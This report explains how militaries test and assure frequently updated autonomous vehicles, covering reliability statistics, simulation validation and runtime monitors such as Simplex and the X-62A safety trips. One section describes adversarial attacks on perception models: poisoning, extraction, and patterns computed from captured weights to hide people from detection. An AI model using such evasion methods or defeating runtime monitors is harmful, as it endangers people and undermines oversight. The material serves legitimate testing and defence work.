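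In Stage 3, the team must show that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is seldom possible. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that distinguishes 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify the combinations it lacks and explain why each gap is acceptable. Accuracy depends on the people who label the images. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists first labelled the scans by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The same model had 30% fewer errors with the labels settled by discussion.

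The team must repeat Stage 6 for each update, and it returns to earlier stages if the results show a problem there. AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so if the hazard analysis overlooked people lying on the ground, the team could produce every artefact correctly and still field a vehicle that runs them over.

AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. These systems generate their own data as they act, usually in a simulator, so Stage 3 produces plans for training, internal tests and verification instead of datasets. The simulator has to behave realistically and cover the operating environment. This addresses part of what the Pentagon's manual leaves out. However, Imrie and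 colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that needs to reach its goal in only 60% of missions, which is a much easier problem than driving a loaded truck among soldiers.

### Compression for the onboard computer

Developers train models on powerful computers and often have to shrink them for the vehicle. One common method stores each weight less precisely. A network with 50 million weights takes 200 megabytes at four bytes per weight and 50 megabytes at one byte. The smaller version also usually runs faster, which helps a planner that must compute a new route every 100 milliseconds. However, rounding the weights changes the model's outputs, so the compressed model may fail on images that the original handled correctly.

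Compression can make a model much worse at recognising a rare case while barely changing its overall score. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 test pictures show people lying down. The original model recognises nine of them and the compressed model only five. If nothing else changes, the total correct falls from 970 to 966, and the compressed model still passes. Testers therefore need separate scores for the situations that matter most for safety.

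The Department of Defense requires testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion when a program installs a model on different platforms. If the fleet has three hardware configurations and each needs its own compressed version, the team has three models to test. Hawkins and colleagues add that the target computer may be too weak to run the chosen model, in which case the team may need to develop another. Discovering this early keeps testers from using up their hidden images on a model the computer can't run.

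### Testing perception against an enemy

Ordinary tests sample the conditions a vehicle will probably meet, but an enemy will look for conditions in which it fails. Under the Pentagon's manual, realistic tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning, evasion (deceiving the model while it is running), and attempts to learn about the model by querying it or extracting information from it.

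Testers usually begin an evasion test on a computer. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate which small changes to an image would best hide a person from it. An enemy that captured a vehicle might be able to do the same. The testers then print the resulting pattern on a cape or a net and drive towards it on a closed track, because a pattern that works on a screen may fail at an angle or in the rain. They should also try simple methods such as mud, smoke and bright lights, which require no knowledge of the model.

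In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends repeating adversarial tests with varied attacks and checking each layer of defence. It also warns that the results depend on assumptions about how an enemy will behave. Once developers have trained a model on pictures of a particular adversarial cape, passing a test with that cape is little evidence that the model can handle a different one.

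Mathematical proof can replace some of the sampling. Hawkins and colleagues report that engineers used automated solvers to check a neural network that advises uncrewed aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions, and to confirm that its alerts were consistent. Proofs are much harder for models that process images, because each image contains so many numbers. A proof might establish that the model gives the same answer for one picture as long as no pixel changes by more than 6% of its range. Hawkins and colleagues note that such a result does little to show how the model performs in rain.

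### Recording the system's internal decisions

When a vehicle fails to brake, testers need to find out which part caused the failure. The Pentagon recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning built-in tools that record sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision.

Suppose the supply vehicle hits a crouching dummy in the grass. The log shows that the camera image was clear, which rules out a broken camera, and that the model gave the dummy a score of 0.4, below the planner's threshold of 0.5. The team can then examine whether the threshold is too high or the training data contains too few crouching people. If the score had been 0.9, the fault would probably lie in the planner or the brakes, and collecting more pictures would waste time. The same records can also show that a vehicle passed the test by luck, because it stopped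 for a nearby bush without detecting the dummy.

The log does not show why the model gave a score of 0.4. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testers may need other tools to explain AI components, and that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking. It also warns about the cost and the volume of data. At 5 megabytes a second, one hour of driving produces 18 gigabytes, far too much for a weak satellite link. Recording also uses some of the vehicle's processing time, so the team should test the vehicle with the recording settings it will have in the field.

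### When the world changes

A model can become less reliable without any change to the software. Engineers call this drift. The inputs may change, as when snow covers the track, or they may look much the same but mean something different, as when an enemy starts to hide weapons in civilian trucks. Latent AI, a company that supplies tools to the US Navy, quotes a Pentagon official who pointed out that the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than off Hawaii, and that enemy tactics constantly change.

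Under the Pentagon's manual, testers must make it possible to detect data drift promptly and support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. To detect drift, a team can summarise the training images, for example by their brightness and contrast, and compare the summary with images from the field. It can also watch for a fall in the model's confidence. Neither method measures accuracy. Fresh snow may trigger an alarm even though the model still works well. New camouflage may cause the model to miss nearly all soldiers without changing the summary. To find the error rate, people have to label a random sample of field images.

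Retraining can correct drift but also cause new faults. A model retrained to recognise people in snow may become worse at recognising them in tall grass, so the team needs to keep its old test images as regression tests. The program manager must also plan which changes after fielding will lead to new operational tests.

### Retraining mine-detection models in days

The US Navy has retrained and redeployed models in the field through Project AMMO, which it runs with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The models help uncrewed underwater vehicles recognise mines and other threats. In autumn 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit hired five companies to build prototype tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models. According to ExecutiveBiz, the Navy tried the tools in an exercise a year later. Teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them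 to the operators. The Defense Innovation Unit reported that the tools cut update time by 97%.

Before the project, an update could take up to six months, so a 97% cut would leave about five and a half days. Domino Data Lab, which integrates the tools, has published more than one set of figures. In an earlier set, carried by Defense and Munitions, retraining fell from 12 months to two weeks and deployment from six months to two weeks. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives six days for each. All the figures show a drop from months to days or weeks, but they all come from the project's sponsor or a supplier.

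Some of the improvement came from no longer holding software updates until hardware maintenance. Domino explains that the Navy used to update the recognition software only when the vehicles came in for that maintenance, and that the project separated the two schedules. Other programs with the same bottleneck could see a similar gain, but those that already update their software separately would probably gain less.

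These figures measure speed and do not show whether the new models found more mines or raised fewer false alarms. According to Verdict, a Navy commander said that the project had improved the service's ability to detect targets, but only in general terms. The Navy has continued to pay for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports an award that extended the project beyond mines, and in April 2026 the Navy signed a further contract worth up to $99.7 million.

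The new contract came as the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), Domino's chief operating officer claims that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. To check the updated model, testers would need sonar images of Iranian mines on a similar seabed that the developers had not used. Very few images may be available at the start of a crisis, and training on all of them would probably produce a better model but leave none for testing. The Navy could have people or a different sensor check the areas that the new model reports as clear, which would make up for some of the missing evidence but use up part of the time saved.

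## What tests can show before the next update

A team that releases software every two weeks has about that long to test each version before the next one replaces it. Tests can reveal common faults in that time but provide little evidence about rare ones. Two papers from the early 1990s show how large this problem is for software that must almost never fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has watched a program run without failure and knows nothing else about it. After t₀ failure-free hours, they calculated, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

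t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A supply vehicle that has driven for 40 hours without failure therefore has an 80% chance of completing another 10 hours and an even chance of completing another 40. Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing would have to run for a billion hours without failure to give even odds of another billion.

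Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. The wait was about 114,000 years with 10 copies running continuously, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

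The supply vehicle can be less reliable than an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated technology to protect against an enemy, while simple designs are favoured for protecting against the system's own faults. Demonstrating even a modest reliability target still takes far more than a fortnight.

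### The limit on failure-free tests

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In the assurance case for release 4.2, the vehicle detected a dummy in the grass in all 60 trial runs. The formula gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the failure probability, so a vehicle that misses about one person in 20 could still produce this perfect record. The 95% describes the test rather than the vehicle. If the true failure probability were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce a perfect record.

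The same reasoning applies to driving time. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of driving T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), and the 95% upper confidence limit on r after T failure-free hours is about 3/T. After 40 failure-free hours, the team can claim only that the rate is below about 0.075 per hour, or one failure every 13 hours. To claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, it needs about 300,000 failure-free hours.

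A fleet of 60 vehicles, each driving six hours a day, would take about two years and four months to accumulate the required 300,000 hours. By then, a team that releases every two weeks would have shipped about 60 more versions. In two weeks the fleet would drive 5,040 hours, enough to support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per 1,700 hours. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, and fixing the fault would create a new release with no driving hours of its own.

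The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 60 runs covered six arrangements of dummy and grass, 10 times each. If repeats of one arrangement nearly always give the same result, the runs may be worth little more than six, which support a limit no lower than 39%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases in which, because of correlation, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A plausible reason is that a long run of identical results suggests the tests are too alike.

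A program also has to set a target failure rate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how the car-safety standard ISO 21448 does this for automatic emergency brakes. The standard's example divides the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and requires that the brakes cause unintended stops no more often than these collisions occur. An army could set a target in the same way from the accident record of its crewed trucks, but that record would not include accidents that only an uncrewed truck could have.

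### Reliability growth

When tests do produce failures, engineers fix the faults and can use the trend to estimate the current failure rate. The Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, is a common way to do this. It represents the expected number of failures by test time t as

N(t) = λt^β.

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. The system is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if β is above 1.

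Suppose the vehicle has failed 20 times by 100 hours and 30 times by 200 hours. Doubling the time multiplied the failures by 1.5, so 2^β = 1.5 and β is about 0.58. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), which equals βN/t. At 200 hours this is 0.58 × 30/200, or about one failure per 11 hours. The average over the whole test was one per 6.7 hours, so the model's estimate of the current rate reflects the improvement from the team's fixes.

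That credit is uncertain. This curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit is no check on whether it is the right curve. Even if the team uses the exact time of each of the 30 failures, the 95% range for β runs from about 0.4 to 0.8.

The model also predicts slow progress. If the trend continued, the vehicle would need about 37,000 hours of testing and fixing to reach one failure per 100 hours, and more than 70 million years to reach one per 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so engineers remove them early and the remaining ones take longer to find. In test data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of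 running. Butler and Finelli used a different growth model and found the same obstacle.

A software update breaks several of the model's assumptions:

- The failure rate is supposed to follow a smooth curve, but an update changes it in one step. A new feature can raise it.
- Test conditions are supposed to stay the same. If the team tests release 4.6 on a track and release 4.7 in a forest, the curve mixes changes in the software with changes in difficulty.
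- Fixes are supposed to help, at least on average. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that only long failure-free use seems able to rule this out.

For these reasons, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that growth models alone cannot support a claim about a new version, which needs some road testing of its own. The models are better suited to planning. The Department of Defense includes performance growth curves in its autonomy guidebook, and a flattened curve suggests that more of the same testing will achieve little.

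### Prior confidence

The vehicle's design and earlier checks can also provide grounds for confidence. Bayesian methods combine that prior confidence with the test results. But an assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when testing produces few or no failures, unjustified details of those probabilities can determine the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal. The method then finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

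For failure-free tests, the least favourable case has just two possibilities: the vehicle either barely meets its goal ε or barely misses the claimed limit p. With prior confidence θ in the goal, the starting odds are θ to 1 − θ. Each successful trial improves them slightly, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The number of trials is therefore about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Suppose the team wants to claim that the supply vehicle fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000, and its engineering goal was one in 10,000. If the team is 90% confident before testing that the vehicle meets that goal, it needs about 830 failure-free trips instead of the usual 3,000. At 50% confidence it needs about 3,300, and at 10% about 5,700. Zhao and colleagues give corresponding figures for showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The standard method requires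 275 million fatality-free miles. Their method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10%.

The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple, well-verified safety subsystem and on experience with similar products. The team could use its own record instead, but only if it knew that its past releases had met their target, which two weeks of testing could not show. If it knew that the last eight had all done so, a rule that Littlewood and Strigini use would give the ninth a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, of meeting the target too.

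### Evidence from the previous release

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. A program that applied this rule strictly would have to discard its 300,000 test hours after even a trivial update. To keep them all, it would have to assume that the update did not make the software less reliable.

Zhao and colleagues calculate an intermediate answer from the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the table below, the old version has just enough failure-free experience (69 million miles for the car and 830 trips for the supply vehicle) to support the claim. The car figures come from their paper, and the supply vehicle figures apply their formula to the example above.

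| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further trips for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 2,200 |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, even though it starts with the old version's record. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with it. If there are independent grounds for confidence in the new version, the assessor may do better to start from those instead.

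More experience with the old version can eventually increase the number of extra trips needed. A very long perfect record shows that the old version was excellent, which makes it harder for the new one to be as good, so the remaining doubt matters more.

A small doubt has a large effect in a simpler case too. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers replacing a system whose failure probability is known. Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 uses, and an assessor is 99% sure that the replacement is no worse. The replacement's worst-case expected failure probability is then about 1.1%, or 11 times the old system's, because the assessor's beliefs allow a 1% chance that the replacement fails every time.

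Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one, which is optimistic even if the new system is certainly better. Suppose an update turns a fault that appears on one trip in 10 into one that appears on one trip in 1,000. The vehicle has improved, but 100 test trips, which would almost certainly have exposed the old fault, have a 90% chance of missing the new one.

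The team therefore needs strong evidence that the change is small. Code isolation helps if it rules out effects on the brakes or on timing. Open-loop tests, which replay recorded scenes, can also compare the two planners. If the planners agree on all of 30,000 representative scenes, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate of disagreement is one scene in 10,000. The new planner can choose a worse route than the old one only when they disagree, so this also limits the added risk. However, a trip might contain 500 scenes, which would allow up to 5% extra risk per trip. The new planner would also still need closed-loop tests and tests on the vehicle's own computer.

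Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, model an unchanged automated car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work. If a vehicle got new software and a new posting in the same month, an assessor would have to justify both changes.

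Old records are also less useful if they lack detail. A log may list four mistakes by the person detector but not whether it missed people or made the vehicle brake for no reason. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A team that hopes to reuse evidence should therefore record the type of each failure from the first release onward.

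American rules on reusing test results also cover operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual for operational testers, requires them to make the most of all relevant data and match the amount of testing to the risk. If the data from development is insufficient, they must run independent tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says it is developing methods that use prior knowledge to test systems that keep changing.

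### When a simulation counts as evidence

A thousand processors, each simulating driving at 10 times normal speed, could complete 300,000 hours of driving in 30 hours. The 3/T formula would then support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, but only for the simulated vehicle. If the simulator does not model how wet grass reflects radar, more runs will not reveal failures that depend on those reflections.

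In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts are then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. For example, an oracle that counts only collisions will pass a vehicle that stopped 10 centimetres from a soldier.

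To make a simulation credible, engineers have to compare it with live data. They should choose the quantities that matter and the largest acceptable error before they see the results. They then run the same scenarios in the simulator and on the real vehicle, excluding any live runs used to tune the simulator. They should compare the extremes as well as the averages, because a simulator can match the vehicle's average stopping distance but not its longest.

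In an invented example, the simulated vehicle stops from 20 kilometres an hour in an average of 5.3 metres on dry ground and 5.6 metres on wet grass. On the test track, the real vehicle takes 5.5 and 7.4 metres. The team might accept the 0.2-metre gap on dry ground. The gap on wet grass is 1.8 metres, a fifth of the 9-metre margin in the assurance case for release 4.2. The team can use the simulator only for dry ground, or correct its tyre model and repeat the comparison with new live runs.

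Limits like this should be part of the simulator's approval. The Department of Defense's manual requires that any simulation critical to the goals of an operational test be verified, validated and accredited. Accreditation means that an official has accepted the simulation for a particular use. A simulator accredited for braking on dry tracks provides no evidence about detecting people in snow, and a new tyre or camera can make the original comparison out of date.

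DOT&E also calls for validation with live data. It credits the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator for combat aircraft, with making adequate testing of the F-35 possible, because testers could not create equally dense enemy defences in open air. That is a strong reason to use a simulator, but it also means testers cannot check the simulator directly in the conditions where they need it most. They have to validate the parts they can observe, such as how one radar detects one aircraft, then argue that the combination is realistic. DOT&E championed the simulator, and its director's account of the tests gives no measured difference between simulated and real performance.

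Research on cars has not solved this problem either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results agree, but describes it as a first step. In research funded by the car-parts company Continental, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing. They found that every method had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

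### Searching for failures

An automated search looks for difficult situations, while random tests mostly cover easy ones. Suppose a scenario has five settings, such as the height of the grass and the speed of a person stepping out, with 20 possible values each. Running all 3.2 million combinations would take one computer about a year at 10 seconds each. A search program starts with a few hundred, measures how close the vehicle came to hitting the person in each, and varies the worst cases to create the next batch. It may find a collision within a few thousand runs.

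The Department of Defense recommends automated searches for outliers and tests near the boundary between success and failure. Tests near the boundary are especially useful for comparing releases. If release 4.6 can stop for a person who steps out 8 metres ahead but release 4.7 needs 10 metres, the software has become worse at stopping, even if both releases pass every standard test.

The search can show that a failure exists, but the 3/n formula does not apply to its results. The search selects difficult scenarios, so one collision in 2,000 runs does not mean that the vehicle will hit somebody on one trip in 2,000. A search that finds no collision also does not prove that none is possible, since the program may have covered the wrong range of scenarios or varied the wrong settings.

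To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to know how often each difficult situation occurs. If a situation arises on one trip in 50,000 and the vehicle fails in it half the time, it adds one failure per 100,000 trips. Statistical methods can do this for many situations at once, but Salako and Muhammad point out that these methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation. In war, the frequencies may also change as soon as the enemy discovers which situations make the vehicle fail.

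*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* found that neither selected scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test. For a fortnightly release, searching for scenarios that make the vehicle fail is probably the best use of limited time, because it can find a serious new fault overnight. The team can then add these failures, with variations on each, to the regression tests. As with learned models, testers still need a separate representative sample to estimate how often the vehicle fails.

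### Narrower claims

The team can also limit its claim to a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this could work for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests cannot predict failure-free operation over the lifetime of the whole fleet, but they may give enough confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, that record becomes evidence for the next six months, when more aircraft will be flying.

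Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives three supply vehicles a 91% chance of driving a total of 100 hours without a failure after 1,000 failure-free test hours. If the unit updates all 60 vehicles and they drive 5,040 hours in the first fortnight, the chance falls to 17%. A staged rollout therefore limits how many failure-free hours the team has to claim, as well as the damage from a fault. But an update in the middle of the rollout interrupts the collection of evidence, so the team may have to hold back new features until enough vehicles have used the current release.

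The team can also limit a claim to fewer places and conditions. It might approve release 4.7 only for daylight driving on a closed supply road, where it has the most experience and few people are at risk. A simple monitor that can stop the vehicle would further reduce what the team has to prove about the planner through testing. These restrictions make the vehicle less useful, and a commander who needs supplies moved at night will have to wait for more tests or accept a risk that nobody has measured.

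## Runtime monitors that limit untrusted software

If a team cannot show in two weeks of testing that a new route planner is safe enough, it can add a small, separate program that checks the planner's commands and stops the vehicle before a mistake causes harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance because the check happens while the system is running.

The US Air Force already uses a runtime monitor to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works the same way whatever causes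 the dive, so a similar monitor can protect against a faulty autopilot.

### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It has four parts: a complex controller, a simple backup that engineers have verified, a monitor and a switch. On the uncrewed supply vehicle, they might work like this:

1. The route planner, which is the complex controller, sends a command to continue at 20 kilometres an hour.
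2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be at the next check, a tenth of a second later, and calculates whether the brakes could still stop it before the nearest obstacle.
3. If they could, the switch passes the planner's command to the wheels.
4. If they could not, the switch ignores the planner and connects the backup, which applies the brakes.

The vehicle needs 6 metres to stop from that speed and travels about 0.6 metres between checks. With an obstacle 10 metres ahead, the planner keeps control. At 6.5 metres the backup takes over, because by the next check the vehicle would be too close to stop in time.

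For the design to be safe, the switch to the backup must occur while the backup can still recover. A vehicle that has broken no limit so far may already be past that point. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver or computer could prevent the crash. Engineers therefore have to distinguish the states they allow from the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe.

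The monitor, switch and backup all need thorough verification, but they are much simpler than the planner. Hobbs and colleagues state that verifying safety becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the work when that controller changes. This suits a team that ships a new planner every fortnight. However, the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle and fails if the real vehicle behaves very differently. Hobbs and colleagues also intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. With a poor planner, a supply vehicle could remain safe by braking every 50 metres but deliver very little.

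### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for this design, F3269. The standards organisation ASTM International issued it in 2017 and replaced it in 2021 with a second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which is still active. This edition was written for uncrewed aircraft, though it may also suit some crewed aircraft and ground systems.

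In the standard, the complex function can be any hardware or software, including machine learning, not developed to accepted aviation rules such as DO-178C. The standard calls the backup a recovery function, and an aircraft may have several. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor relies on it. All the protective parts must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. These parts protect the aircraft only in conditions where the monitor can detect a danger and a recovery function can deal with it. If a monitor can detect ice on the wings but no recovery manoeuvre works with ice on them, the aircraft has no runtime assurance in icy weather.

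The 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex function after initial certification and is meant to keep later changes to the approval small. That suits frequent releases, but following the standard is not itself approval. ASTM also leaves the integration of hardware and software outside the standard's scope, so it must be considered separately, and an update can undermine a monitor through that integration.

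### A minimum-altitude monitor

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must never go below 300 metres. The monitor has to start the recovery higher up, because the aircraft keeps sinking while the electronics react and then while the wings slow its descent. If the aircraft sinks at speed v, the total delay is t and the net upward acceleration is a, it loses a height of

vt + v²/(2a).

At a sink rate of 100 metres a second, with half a second of delay and 40 m/s² of net acceleration, this is

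100 × 0.5 + 100²/(2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres.

The recovery must therefore begin at 475 metres or higher. A careful team might add a 20-metre buffer and set the monitor to act at 495 metres.

The half-second has to cover every step between the sensor and the control surfaces. According to ASTM's comparison of the two editions, the 2017 edition of F3269 divided it into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to act, and the time for the recovery function to begin moving the aircraft. If the aircraft is upside down, it also has to roll upright before it can pull up.

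An update to the camera software can invalidate the calculation behind the monitor, the switch and the backup without changing any of them. If the update keeps a shared processor busy, and altitude readings reach the monitor 0.3 seconds later than before, the aircraft sinks another 30 metres before it starts to recover and loses 205 metres in all. Starting from 495 metres, it reaches 290, 10 metres below the limit. If the limit had been the ground, the aircraft would have hit it at about 28 metres a second.

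Other changes can do the same. A heavier payload that cuts the net acceleration to 30 m/s² raises the height loss to 217 metres. New mission software that commands a dive at 150 m/s raises it to 356 metres. A fixed threshold high enough for that dive would needlessly interrupt gentle descents, since an aircraft sinking at 20 m/s can recover within 15 metres. The threshold should therefore vary with the sink rate.

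Hobbs and colleagues are right that a new planner does not require redoing the proof, as long as the release leaves the monitor's assumptions intact. A pipeline can check some of these assumptions automatically. For example, it could measure the total delay of every release on the hardware bench and block the release if the delay exceeds half a second. The test should use the longest delay under heavy load, not the average. The monitor must be running during the test, since the Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance itself uses computing time. An engineer would still have to review changes to the payload, sensors and permitted manoeuvres.

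### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch to a full pull-up interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention, which limits commands more tightly as the danger gets closer. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, h can be the height above that altitude. The controller must then obey

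dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. This means that the aircraft may sink only in proportion to the height it has left. With α at 0.2 per second, it may sink at 100 metres a second when it is 500 metres above the limit, at 20 metres a second when it is 100 metres above, and not at all at the limit.

The constant α has to suit the aircraft. At 1 per second, the rule would let the aircraft sink at 100 metres a second when it is just 100 metres above the limit, but even an immediate pull-up from that sink rate needs 125 metres.

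Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* what they believe is the first use of the method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began its backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn. It then blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup. The pilot has full control far from any limit, and the backup has full control at a limit. In between, the aircraft might follow a mixture of 70% pilot and 30% backup.

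Singletary and colleagues tested their guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, these included a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model represents. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The guardrails began to intervene well above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. The researchers could reduce the bobbing by giving the pilot less control, but chose not to.

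These flights are only partial evidence about supervising an AI agent, which might issue faster or stranger commands than a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* builds on earlier simulations, including those in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), in which a similar filter supervised a neural network flying a model of the X-62A.

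A monitor is hard to test with a well-behaved agent, because the agent may hardly ever trigger it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) plans a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network rejoins a formation. The plan includes separate tests that replace the network with a scripted controller to exercise the collision-avoidance and boundary functions.

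### The X-62A and its AI pilots

The X-62A, or VISTA, is the best-documented case of a combat aircraft with runtime protection against AI software. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used the two-seat jet for more than two decades to evaluate experimental flight controls. The Air Current reports that the school upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but left its "safety trips" unchanged. These automatic protections, proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental software, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot.

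The AI agents came mainly from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019 to develop air-combat software that pilots could trust. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents had learned by trial and error in billions of simulated fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so engineers added them before live flights began.

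In December 2022, agents from four ACE developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents. In the same 12-flight campaign, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested its own agents for longer-range combat. Engineers could switch from one program's software to the other's in minutes. DARPA reported no major problems, but the agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation.

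Such differences are easier to correct when engineers can revise an agent and fly it again the same day. An official told AFRL that the safety trips let them do this within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. The safety argument for each flight relied on the trips and the safety pilot, which stayed the same when the agent changed. If a revised agent flew badly, the trips would disconnect it while the aircraft could still recover. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every AI flight test carried a "low risk" rating, meaning it was no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

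Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the four developers, reports that pilots found the agent approached its opponent too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to distance. Engineers built this into its training, and its precision and safety improved in later tests. The engineers revised agents from one flight to the next. Separate rules stopped an engagement if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another.

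The program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In that time the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of over 4,700 lines per flight. Reviewers using conventional methods could hardly have kept up with changes at that rate.

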